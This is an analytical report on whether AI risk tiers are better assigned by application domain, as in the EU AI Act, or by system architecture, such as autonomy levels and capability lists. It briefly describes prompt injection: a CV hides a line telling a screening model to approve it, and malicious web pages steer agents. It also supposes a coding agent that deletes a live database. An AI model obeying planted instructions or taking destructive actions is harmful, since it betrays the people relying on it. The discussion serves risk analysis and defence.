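# Classifying AI risk by system architecture or by application domain

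## Two ways to sort AI systems by risk, and what it means for a tier to predict harm

Regulators and companies cannot examine every AI system with equal care, so many of them sort systems into risk tiers and impose the strictest requirements on the top tier. Use-based classification assigns tiers by a system's purpose or sector, so a program that ranks job applicants gets a higher tier than one that suggests recipes. The European Union's AI Act largely works this way. Architecture-based classification assigns tiers by how engineers have built and connected a system: whether it reads outside documents, whether it can operate other software, how long it runs before a person checks it, and whose machines it runs on. Scoring rubrics for AI agents take this approach.

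Both approaches imply a prediction that systems in the top tier will go wrong more often or more badly than systems outside it. Risk justifies the tier's extra duties only if this prediction is true, and evidence can support or undermine it. Legislators may also have reasons other than risk to single out hiring or policing, such as a belief that people deserve an explanation there whatever the error rate.

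### One model, several deployments

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. A company might first offer one to its staff as a plain chatbot. The model answers from what it learned in training, a person reads the answer, and any harm depends on what that person does next.

The company then adds retrieval, software that fetches documents or web pages at run time and places them in the model's input. The answers can now draw on company files, but anyone who can write into those files can also write into the model's input. This makes prompt injection possible: someone can plant text in material the model reads to make it follow their instructions. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs.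 A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, and predicts the next fragment of text from everything in its input. David C doubts that anyone will ever fully remove this weakness.

In a third version, the company gives the model tools. Tool use means that a model calls software that reads or changes something outside the conversation, such as a customer database or a payment service. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. The line between a chatbot and an agent is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, uses the working test that a system must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a general description of the task. Agents also differ in autonomy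 level, which is how much a system does between points at which a person directs, approves or can stop it. If the model has write access, the planted sentence that used to spoil an answer can make it delete a record. According to David C, the most harm that can result is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

Finally, the company may stop buying access to the model and self-host it, running a copy on its own or rented machines. This usually requires an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download. The copy may give the same answers as before, but the company must now control access, isolate the machines and install updates. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* lists weak isolation and misconfigured software among the common failures of such deployments. The developer's safeguards also become less dependable. *The 2026 Singapore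 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove.

The same architecture can be put to uses with very different stakes. When a plain chatbot runs on a recipe site, a wrong answer usually just ruins a dinner. An answer that overlooks an allergy does far more harm, so even a low-stakes use can occasionally be dangerous. In a hiring office, a recruiter pastes applications into the same chatbot and asks for a shortlist. Even if it errs exactly as often, an error now deprives an applicant of a job, and that applicant never chose to use the system and may never learn that it played a part.

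Several works build this intuition into their methods. *HALF* (2025), a scheme for testing language models for unfairness, weights failures in severe, moderate and mild domains 3:2:1, and it moves a translation system into the severe class when a hospital or an asylum court uses it. The ratio is a design choice, so it reflects the idea that use governs severity but does not test it. *The risk of an AI system*, a contributor's post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, compares one model as a summariser of notes, a ranker of job applications and an agent in a company's finance system. The main risks are lost time, discrimination and financial loss, respectively. The first two cases differ chiefly in use, but the finance agent differs in both use and architecture, so the comparison cannot show which of the two made it dangerous. Much of the real-world evidence has the same problem.

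### Exposure, failure and severity

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, such as obeying planted text or inventing a fact. A realised harm is a consequence that a real party suffered, not just a weakness shown in a test. The failure mode is prompt injection whether a security researcher or a candidate hides the line in the CV. Nobody loses anything in the researcher's test, but there is a realised harm if the candidate's line causes a better applicant to miss the interview.

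The word "incident" is less settled. OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) limits it to events that led to actual harm and calls potential dangers "hazards". *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points out that other definitions also include near misses. A dataset that counts near misses and test results will over-represent the kinds of system researchers like to probe, so it matters which definition a dataset uses.

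Safety engineers have long treated risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces that definition to an international standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. Adding the amount of use gives a simple decomposition:

expected harm = exposure × chance of failure × severity of the consequences

Exposure is the number of systems, uses or miles in which an incident could have happened. The chance of failure is the probability, per unit of exposure, that the system goes wrong in a way that affects someone. Severity is the average harm per failure. To use invented numbers, if a recipe chatbot gives 10,000 answers a month and one in 1,000 causes harm averaging £50, the expected harm is £500 a month. If the same system is used in a hiring office, with the same traffic and error rate but an average harm of £5,000, the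 expected harm is £50,000 a month.

In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) write the expected loss from a single decision as P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]. P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the expected severity of that harm. Under further assumptions, chiefly that a faulty output does harm if and only if something carries it out, P(H | F, A) equals the probability that a faulty output is carried out. Designers can influence this probability directly through approval steps, override controls and the speed of a shutdown.

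They use the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm that released software with a configuration error in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. They calculate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million. They assume that these controls would have let only 15% of failures through, so the figure shows how the formula works but is not evidence that the controls would have been that effective.

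In this scheme, the severity term represents the stakes of the decision domain, and the middle term represents execution controls and oversight. The evidence has to test a similar hypothesis, that architecture mostly affects how likely a system is to fail and how it fails, while use mostly affects how severe the harm is and who is hurt.

### Where the split breaks down

Tool access raises severity as well as the chance of failure. A customer-service model that pays out refunds can lose far more money before anyone notices than one that drafts them for a clerk to approve, even though both serve the same purpose in the same sector. In *R-BED*, a method for deciding whether to authorise a particular AI deployment, Srivastava (2026) notes that a deployment control can limit exposure and severity as well as stop failures from becoming harms. For example, a cap on the size of each refund is a feature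 of the architecture that limits severity.

How a system is used also changes its chance of failure. A hiring system reads documents whose writers have a strong motive to fool it, while a recipe chatbot mostly does not. The sector also affects what people ask and how carefully the operator tests. Srivastava and Sah assume that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. They note that this would be false if highly automated systems attract stricter testing, or if they handle so many decisions that rare cases turn up more often. Stricter testing would lower the probability of failure and more rare cases would raise it, so the assumption could make the estimate too high or too low.

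The formula also omits some harms. Srivastava stresses that harm can occur without technical failure, through intended behaviour or misuse. A screening tool may meet all its buyer's specifications and still exclude applicants who should have had a chance. Use-based tiers arguably handle such cases better because they start from the system's purpose, whereas a list of tools and permissions would not reveal the problem.

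Use and architecture are also correlated. Hospitals may insist that a clinician approve each recommendation, while software firms let coding agents run for hours. If high-stakes sectors limit their systems' autonomy, a use-based tier could look harmless in the records because the systems in it have cautious architectures. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that one should judge the combination of model, application and delegated authority. This is sound engineering advice, but a tiering rule has to rely on a few facts that someone can establish easily and in advance, and it is still unclear which facts are the most informative.

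### What a tier could predict

"Predicts better" can mean three things. An inspectorate with few staff wants to know which systems will have incidents. An insurer also needs to know how severe the incidents will be, since a hundred spoiled summaries may cost less than one wrongful dismissal. A security engineer choosing a control needs to know which failure mode will occur. An engineer who knows that a system is used in recruitment has reason to look for discrimination, but still doesn't know whether the failure will come from a poisoned document, an over-broad permission or a skewed ranking.

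A scheme can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. If the hypothesis is right, architecture should better predict how a system fails, and use should better predict how severe the harm is. It is less certain which would better predict whether a system has incidents, because that depends on how strongly the sector's users and attackers affect the chance of failure.

Lift is a convenient measure of how well a tier predicts which systems will have incidents. It is the tier's share of incidents divided by its share of exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a top tier holds 80% of all incidents and 80% of all deployments. Its lift is 80 ÷ 80, or 1, so the tier predicts nothing, because a random draw of the same size would on average have caught as many incidents. Lift also equals the incident rate inside the tier divided by the overall incident rate, so computing it requires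 data on exposure as well as incidents.

The next table extends the example to two schemes that sort the same 1,000 systems, which had 100 incidents in total. All the figures are invented. The tiers overlap because a hiring system may also have write access.

| Top tier | Incidents (of 100) | Systems (of 1,000) | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| By architecture: can change outside data, if such systems are common | 80 | 800 | 1 |
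| By architecture: can change outside data, if such systems are rare | 80 | 200 | 4 |
| By use: hiring, credit or medicine | 30 | 100 | 3 |

An incident database provides only the incidents column, where the architectural tier leads 80 to 30. Whether it predicts harm better than the use-based tier depends on how many systems have write access, and the answer is different in the first and second rows.

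Lift is only meaningful alongside the share of incidents that a tier captures. A tier that contains 80% of deployments can't have a lift above 1.25, even if it captures every incident. A tier with 1% of deployments and 5% of incidents has a lift of 5, but it misses the other 95% of incidents.

### Why incident counts need exposure data

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, identify three quantities that a raw incident count combines: how readily people notice and report incidents, how widely the systems are used, and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. A risk tier is meant to predict only the last. Differences in reporting can distort a comparison of schemes even when exposure is known. If journalists wrote up one in ten hiring failures and one in a hundred botched database edits, sectors would look ten times more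 informative relative to permissions than they are. News-based collections do favour acute and dramatic events in English-language reports.

A single record also doesn't always correspond to a single harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found two matching records for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Six of the twelve concerned individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts. They estimated that the twelve records together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. The sixfold rise in records is weak evidence that any given conversation had become more dangerous.

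Road vehicles are the main exception. California requires companies that test autonomous cars to report collisions, and it also holds records of the miles driven, so analysts can compute a collision rate. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well media-based records track risk without the state's data. They tried to infer from a public incident database whether the risk from autonomous vehicles was rare, expanding or stable at different times, then compared the results with California's records. In a later version of the study, they report agreement barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If media counts cannot track how risk changes for one well-documented technology, they are a weak basis for ranking whole classes of system by risk.

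*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, but calculating a rate of harm in hiring requires the number of individual hiring decisions that AI shapes, and nobody collects that number. In medicine, the rate could be calculated per model output, per recommendation to which a clinician responds, or per patient visit during which an AI system was running, and each would give a different result for the same injuries.

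The choice of unit can by itself reverse a ranking. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a system may look unlikely to cause harm in a single interaction but very likely to cause some harm over a year across all its users. In the invented table, the hiring, credit and medical systems have a lift of 3 when counted by system. If those 100 systems handled half of all interactions, their lift per interaction would be 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6, and the tier would appear safer than average.

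Some comparisons can be made without these numbers. Researchers can test whether use or architecture better predicts the severity or failure mode of recorded incidents, though the sample includes only incidents that people chose to report. A controlled experiment avoids the problem of exposure because the experimenter decides how many trials each system runs.

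## Classification by use in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and is the leading example of use-based classification in law. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, sets out four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, imposes heavy requirements on high-risk systems, requires openness about some other uses of AI, and places almost no requirements on the rest.

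A provider determines a system's risk level by working through the relevant articles in order. The level depends mostly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, contracts, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains this process most fully. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission promised to adopt a final text by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December, so the details could still change.

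Suppose a small software company sells offices a tool that uses a large language model to summarise long documents in one page. Later, a customer's personnel department uses the tool to rank job applicants.

### Banned practices and regulated products

The company starts with Article 5, which bans nine practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- exploiting people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
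- certain predictions that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in schools
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- live remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places, with some exceptions
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

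The last of the Act's bans took effect on 2 December 2026. The Act does not ban summarising documents, but it might ban a version of the summariser that judged applicants' emotions from their voices in recorded interviews. A version that judged the tone of a cover letter from its text would fall outside that ban, because the European Commission does not count the content of typed text as biometric data.

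Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts, toys, medical devices and cars. Annex I lists these laws. A system is high-risk under this article if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before it goes on sale. Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow official standards, but the AI system is still high-risk if they choose that option. The European Commission explains that the Act builds on the risk classes in each sector's own law and does not create new ones for products.

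A system can be a safety component in two ways. Its purpose may be to prevent harm, as with a camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person steps into its cell. Or its failure may endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The Commission's example is software that tunes a household gas appliance to burn fuel efficiently. Although its purpose isn't safety, it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not, because a fault would leave the house cold or increase the bill.

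In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 6 to include a similar distinction. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The regulation also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

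The summariser is neither a regulated product nor part of one, so the company moves on to Article 6(2).

### The eight areas of Annex III

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Each area has a closed list of uses, so operating in one of these areas does not by itself make a system high-risk. The Commission can change the list only by a formal procedure and under set conditions.

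In employment, the list includes placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, making decisions about promotion and dismissal, and monitoring workers' performance. It covers a system that ranks applicants but not one that summarises contracts and reports.

When the personnel department asks for a ranking, the system's purpose changes, even though the software may not. Under Article 25, a customer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. Since the July amendment, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must supply its documentation, disclose its known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. It is exempt from these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. It is not obvious when a typed instruction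 amounts to a change of purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

The risk tier can also depend on who uses the tool. In the European Commission's examples, software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker is not on the high-risk list when the jobseeker runs it and only the jobseeker sees the results. Software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers or to rank jobseekers for employers. Both tools could compare the same CVs with the same job descriptions by the same method, so an architecture-based scheme would have no basis for separating them. The Act separates them because only the agency controls someone else's access to work.

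### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk tier even though its purpose is on the list. At least one of four conditions must hold:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for instance by making a text clearer.
- It compares finished human decisions with earlier ones, as when software looks for anomalies in a teacher's marking, and does not replace or influence the assessment without proper human review.
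- It does preparatory work, such as indexing documents, before an assessment begins.

The common rationale is that such systems do not materially influence the decision. A provider that meets a condition does not have to show separately that the risk is low.

The European Commission applies these conditions to many recruitment tools. Software is exempt if it organises CVs into a searchable database, schedules interviews or checks an applicant's bar membership against an official register. Software that scores answers, labels candidates "high fit" or lists the top five is not exempt. A tool that drafts job descriptions is exempt if the recruiter supplies the list of skills, but not if the tool determines which skills the job requires.

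A CV summary falls between these examples. If the summariser only extracts employers, dates and degrees, it resembles the database tool. If it presents some experience as more useful than the rest, it makes a value judgement, which the Commission would not accept as a narrow procedural task. Both versions could run on the same model with the same permissions and differ only by a few words in the prompt.

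Profiling rules out the exemption. The Act borrows the term from EU data protection law, where it means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Ranking applicants by suitability fits that definition closely, so the system is high-risk once the customer asks for a ranking, regardless of the four conditions. The rule also applies to less obvious cases. A tool that looks for inconsistencies in a firm's past hiring decisions is exempt if it works on anonymous data, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

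Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before they put the system on the market, they must write down their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the requirements.

### How far the intended purpose reaches

The European Commission determines a system's intended purpose from all the provider's materials, including instructions, contracts, usage policies, advertisements and technical documents. If they present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the system's purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Writing "not for recruitment" in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the provider's own examples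 promote its use in recruitment. If a company's website advertises the summariser for every document in every department, the company may be selling a high-risk system even if no customer has mentioned job applicants.

Adding a human reviewer does not lower the tier either. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for. High-risk status itself requires human oversight, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from that status. It matters only indirectly, as evidence that a task is procedural or preparatory. The draft describes a matching tool whose ranking recruiters are free to override. The tool is still high-risk because the ranking is the main input to their decision. Another example is a background-check tool that flags applicants as high risk. A caseworker formally reviews the files, but may never see the flagged ones in high-volume hiring.

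Under the Commission's position, a human reviewer is not enough to lower a system's risk tier, whereas architecture-based schemes usually give a lower score to systems that require human approval. The Commission takes this position because any provider could otherwise lower its system's tier by appointing a reviewer who accepts every output. The drawback is that a system that rejects job applicants by itself gets the same label as one that suggests a ranking to an attentive recruiter.

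Dividing the work among several agents does not exempt a system either. Suppose one agent extracts facts from CVs, a second scores them and a third drafts the shortlist. The extraction agent might qualify for an exemption by itself, but the Commission treats linked components as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, and it expressly includes agents that act through linked steps. A component stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to that decision.

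The table shows how several versions of the summariser would probably fare under the draft.

| Version of the summariser | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises contracts and reports, and all materials exclude hiring | Not high-risk | No listed use |
| Same software, marketed for every task in every department | May be high-risk | The purpose includes listed uses |
| Files CV details in a searchable database | Exempt | Limited task with no material influence on selection |
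| Ranks applicants for a recruiter, who decides | High-risk | Evaluates candidates and profiles them |
| Separate agents extract, score and shortlist | High-risk | The agents count as one system |

### Transparency duties and dates

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The provider of a summariser with a chat window would need to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. It is less clear whether the summaries need a mark, because the Act exempts assistive editing that does not substantially alter the input. The law firm COBALT notes that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose generators were already on the market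 by then had until 2 December to start marking their output.

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

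Systems already on the market when the requirements take effect will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Whether an older system must comply can therefore depend on a change in its design, even though its risk tier does not.

Because of the delay, no provider has had to meet the high-risk requirements, so nobody can yet measure whether they prevent harm. Researchers can still test the classification by working out which tier would have covered the systems in past incidents.

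### Where the Act looks at technical properties

How a system works matters to some extent under the Act, starting with the definition of an AI system. Article 3(1) covers machine-based systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy", may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. These properties determine whether the Act applies, but greater autonomy does not by itself move a system into a higher risk tier.

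The product route uses technical evidence more directly. The European Commission compares two ways a system can be a safety component: it can have a safety purpose, or its failure can be dangerous. An assessor judges the purpose from instructions and promotional material, which the provider controls. To judge the danger of failure, the assessor studies the system's architecture and failure modes, over which the provider has less say. Even so, the route's second condition for high-risk status is met only if the product's own law requires an independent check. Without that requirement, a badly designed component does not make the product high-risk.

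The new ban on generating sexual images applies different tests to providers and deployers. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. A provider can break it without that purpose if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the output foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council were therefore willing to judge a system by how it is built where they thought a statement of purpose would be too easy to evade.

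The Act's largest technical element is a separate tier for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' systems. According to European Parliament Research, the Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The most capable models are classed as having "systemic risk", and their providers have extra risk-management duties. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

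The Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used in training, the types of input and output, and the number of business and other users. Point (e) covers the model's capabilities, including its autonomy and the tools available to it. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for a designation.

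But this tier applies to the model, regardless of how it is deployed. If the office lets its summariser edit the payroll database, the amount of computation used in training stays the same, and the model's provider may not know about the new permission. The model has the same status whether a customer runs it as a plain chatbot or lets it make payments. Retrieval, write access and self-hosting, which changed the danger in the earlier example of one model in several deployments, mostly do not affect the Act's tiers.

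Under the Commission's guidance, agents are not a separate category, because the existing definitions of systems and models already cover them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and its interface usually makes it an AI system, so the rules for both apply. An agent is high-risk only if it meets the ordinary conditions in Article 6. The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities may require safeguards in its design. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage" and has invited bids for technical work on testing their safety and security.

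The new Annex XIV, a list of codes for the bodies that carry out conformity assessments, has a code for emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI". The code shows which technologies a body is competent to assess and does not affect which systems are high-risk.

### The case for tiers based on use

The main argument for the Act's approach is that people suffer injuries and lose rights through particular uses. This argument concerns the severity term in the formula for expected harm. The European Commission justifies the recruitment entry by pointing out that employers know far more than applicants about the job and the process, and that their decisions control access to a livelihood. Both points are true whatever software the employer buys. The law firm Freshfields sees a similar pattern in the draft's examples, which treat AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions about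 people's opportunities, services or rights.

Critics can object that a system's tier indicates little about its chance of failure. A ranking tool that reads attachments from strangers and can send emails is in the same tier as one that reads only a fixed application form. Defenders of the Act can fairly answer that the tier determines only who must manage risk, and that the details come afterwards. The high-risk requirements cover robustness, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, so the provider of the first tool would have to deal with the attachments. This answer holds only for systems in the high-risk tier, because the requirements do not apply to equally fragile systems outside it.

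Classifying by use also fits existing law, since product regulators, labour courts and data protection authorities already organise their work by purpose. For example, the Commission draws on a Court of Justice ruling to decide when recruitment begins. The court held that an employer's discriminatory statements about future hires can be unlawful before any formal recruitment. "Autonomy level" has no comparable history of disputes and rulings to give it a precise meaning.

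Established legal categories can still match harm poorly. Scoring an individual's creditworthiness is high-risk, but under the draft, scoring a company's owner whose credit backs a loan to the company is not, because the company is the main beneficiary. A mistaken score could damage the owner just as badly. The software is also no less likely to err, though one could defend the distinction by arguing that business borrowers accept more risk than consumers.

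A third argument is that rules about use survive technical change. A rule on ranking applicants applies equally to a simple statistical formula, a language model or a team of agents, whereas a rule about particular components can be out of date within a few years. The Act's history gives this argument mixed support. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one during negotiations, conceding that use-based tiers could not deal with everything, and the chapter includes a compute threshold that will also need updating. The 2026 ban on sexual images mainly added a use to the list, which shows that the list was out of date but not that listing uses was a mistake.

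A regulator can also establish a system's intended purpose in advance by reading a brochure in an afternoon, while tracing every permission of an agent takes engineers and access. The weakness is that the regulator relies on the provider's own description. The Commission reads all the materials together, which makes a false disclaimer harder to sustain. But a provider that consistently describes its product as an office assistant can still keep it out of the high-risk tier, even if it knows that some customers will use it to judge people. The Act treats that use as foreseeable misuse, not as part of the intended purpose.

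### Objections and replies

General-purpose agents are the hardest case for the scheme because they have no single purpose. The same agent might book travel and sort applications. The Commission addresses this with the rule about broadly applicable systems, which requires a provider that does not want responsibility for listed uses to exclude them clearly and consistently.

This closes an obvious loophole, but it could weaken the tier as a predictor. In an invented example where listed uses account for 10% of deployments, the tier's lift could be as high as 10. If the rule brought in enough general assistants to raise that share to 70%, the highest possible lift would fall to about 1.4, and the label would be of little use to an inspector deciding where to look first. If providers exclude the listed uses instead, responsibility shifts to customers who change the purpose, many of whom may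 not realise they have become providers.

Another objection is that legislators chose the list by political judgement rather than from incident data. The Commission's reasons for the entries do concern power, dependence and rights, not rates of harm. The best reply is that suitable data did not exist, and waiting for it would have meant letting the harms happen first.

The Act requires an annual review of the list. Before adding a use, the Commission must weigh the factors in Article 7, which include how widely people use the system, how autonomously it acts and whether it has already caused harm. Autonomy can therefore influence which uses join the list, even though it does not decide whether an individual system falls under a listed use. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but there is no equivalent general duty for ordinary systems outside the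 tier. This may skew the evidence for future reviews, because listed uses will produce more reports even if they are no more dangerous, and those reports will tend to confirm the existing list.

The objection most relevant to current agents concerns coding. An agent that maintains an online shop's software and can change its live systems could delete the order database in seconds. Yet writing code is not a banned practice, the agent is not part of a regulated product, and maintaining a shop's software is not an Annex III use. The agent might come under the critical infrastructure entry if it were a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, but an ordinary shop is not critical infrastructure. Apart from any transparency duties, the agent would be in the lowest tier.

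One reply is that the Act places the agent in a low tier deliberately. The high-risk tier exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the European Commission explicitly says that purely financial loss does not count as endangerment in a product. A shop that loses its orders can rely on its contracts, backups and insurance. The provider of the underlying model may also have systemic-risk duties, which include considering how the model behaves as an agent. On this view, the low tier reflects a judgement about whose losses the law should prevent, and frequent database deletions would not prove that judgement wrong.

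That reply is reasonable for a shop but weaker for a hospital or a benefits office, where the same agent could destroy records that patients or claimants need. Its purpose would still be software maintenance, so its tier would stay the same unless it counted as part of a system with a listed purpose. The model provider's duties do not address this risk either, since the provider does not decide which databases the agent can access or whether anyone must approve a deletion.

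## Classification by architecture: autonomy levels, capability lists and scoring rubrics

The shop's coding agent is in the EU AI Act's lowest tier because maintaining software is not a listed use. Classifying it by architecture would probably put it near the top, because it can change a live system without anyone's approval and the change may be permanent.

Architecture-based schemes take three main forms. Autonomy scales rank agents by how much they do without their users' involvement. Capability lists give the kinds of action an agent can take, with the risks and controls for each. Scoring rubrics rate a larger set of properties and combine the ratings into a tier. The main examples are voluntary guidance or research proposals, so companies can adopt, change or ignore them.

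### Autonomy scales

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a five-level scale based on the role that remains for the user, who may be a person or another AI system. They illustrate it with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level, and is always asked for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

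| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but seeks the user's preferences and expertise; the user can comment or pause it but may be unable to take over |
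| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example to get past a login screen |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report alone; the user can watch its logs and shut it down but cannot redirect it |

The model is the same in every row, so Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from an agent's capability. They also distinguish autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs all day in the background without supervision. An agent with many tools that checks with its user before each step has more agency and less autonomy.

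An autonomy level therefore gives little indication of what an agent could damage. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also uses separate settings for which actions an agent may take part in and how independently it may take them. On its scale, an agent at level A2 needs approval for any consequential action, an agent at A3 acts alone within set limits, and an agent at A4 can also delegate to other agents.

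An approval step makes a failure less likely to cause harm only if the approver pays attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users of level 4 agents may approve requests without reading them. They also point out that a safety test might rate a level 5 agent as more dangerous than a level 4 agent because only the level 5 agent can earn money by itself. If the level 4 agent could do the same after one click of approval, the two pose similar risks.

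They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. This is sensible advice, but if developers follow it, few serious harms at level 4 would not show that high autonomy is safe, because the decisions made at that level would be low-stakes.

Feng and colleagues suggest that independent bodies issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without any help, then increase user involvement each round until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate would determine the agent's level.

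This test partly measures competence, although it is meant to measure autonomy separately. An agent that runs without supervision and often fails would need a lot of help to pass, so it would get a low autonomy level. This is a problem if the levels are used as risk tiers, because those tiers should flag unreliable agents that nobody supervises.

Levels on different scales are also not interchangeable, because the same name or number can mean different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents several scales, including one whose level 2 is "AI as a consultant", where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. At level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent leads. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3, modelled on the levels of driving automation, on which level 3 means full automation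 without human oversight. A rule for "level 3 and above" would therefore cover different agents depending on which scale its drafters meant.

### Lists of capabilities

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents the Singapore capability framework, which comes mainly from GovTech, the government's technology agency. It lists thirteen things an agent may be able to do without further human action. Three are cognitive, including planning and delegating to other agents. Seven concern interaction, including searching the internet, making payments and publishing official statements. The three operational capabilities are running code, managing files and data, and changing system settings.

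Capability lists name capabilities rather than individual tools because the two don't correspond one to one. Many search services give an agent the same capability, while a single connector to a code repository lets it read, comment on and change software. A list of approved tools would also go out of date quickly.

A team using the framework first records its agent's capabilities, then takes the relevant entries from a risk register. Each entry links a part of the system to a way it can fail and a resulting hazard. For example, internet access can let outsiders manipulate an agent through prompt injections on malicious websites. The suggested controls are filters that detect injections, software that neutralises special characters in web pages, and a structured search service in place of copying whole pages. Risks from the model, its instructions, its memory and the arrangement of the agents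 apply to every system.

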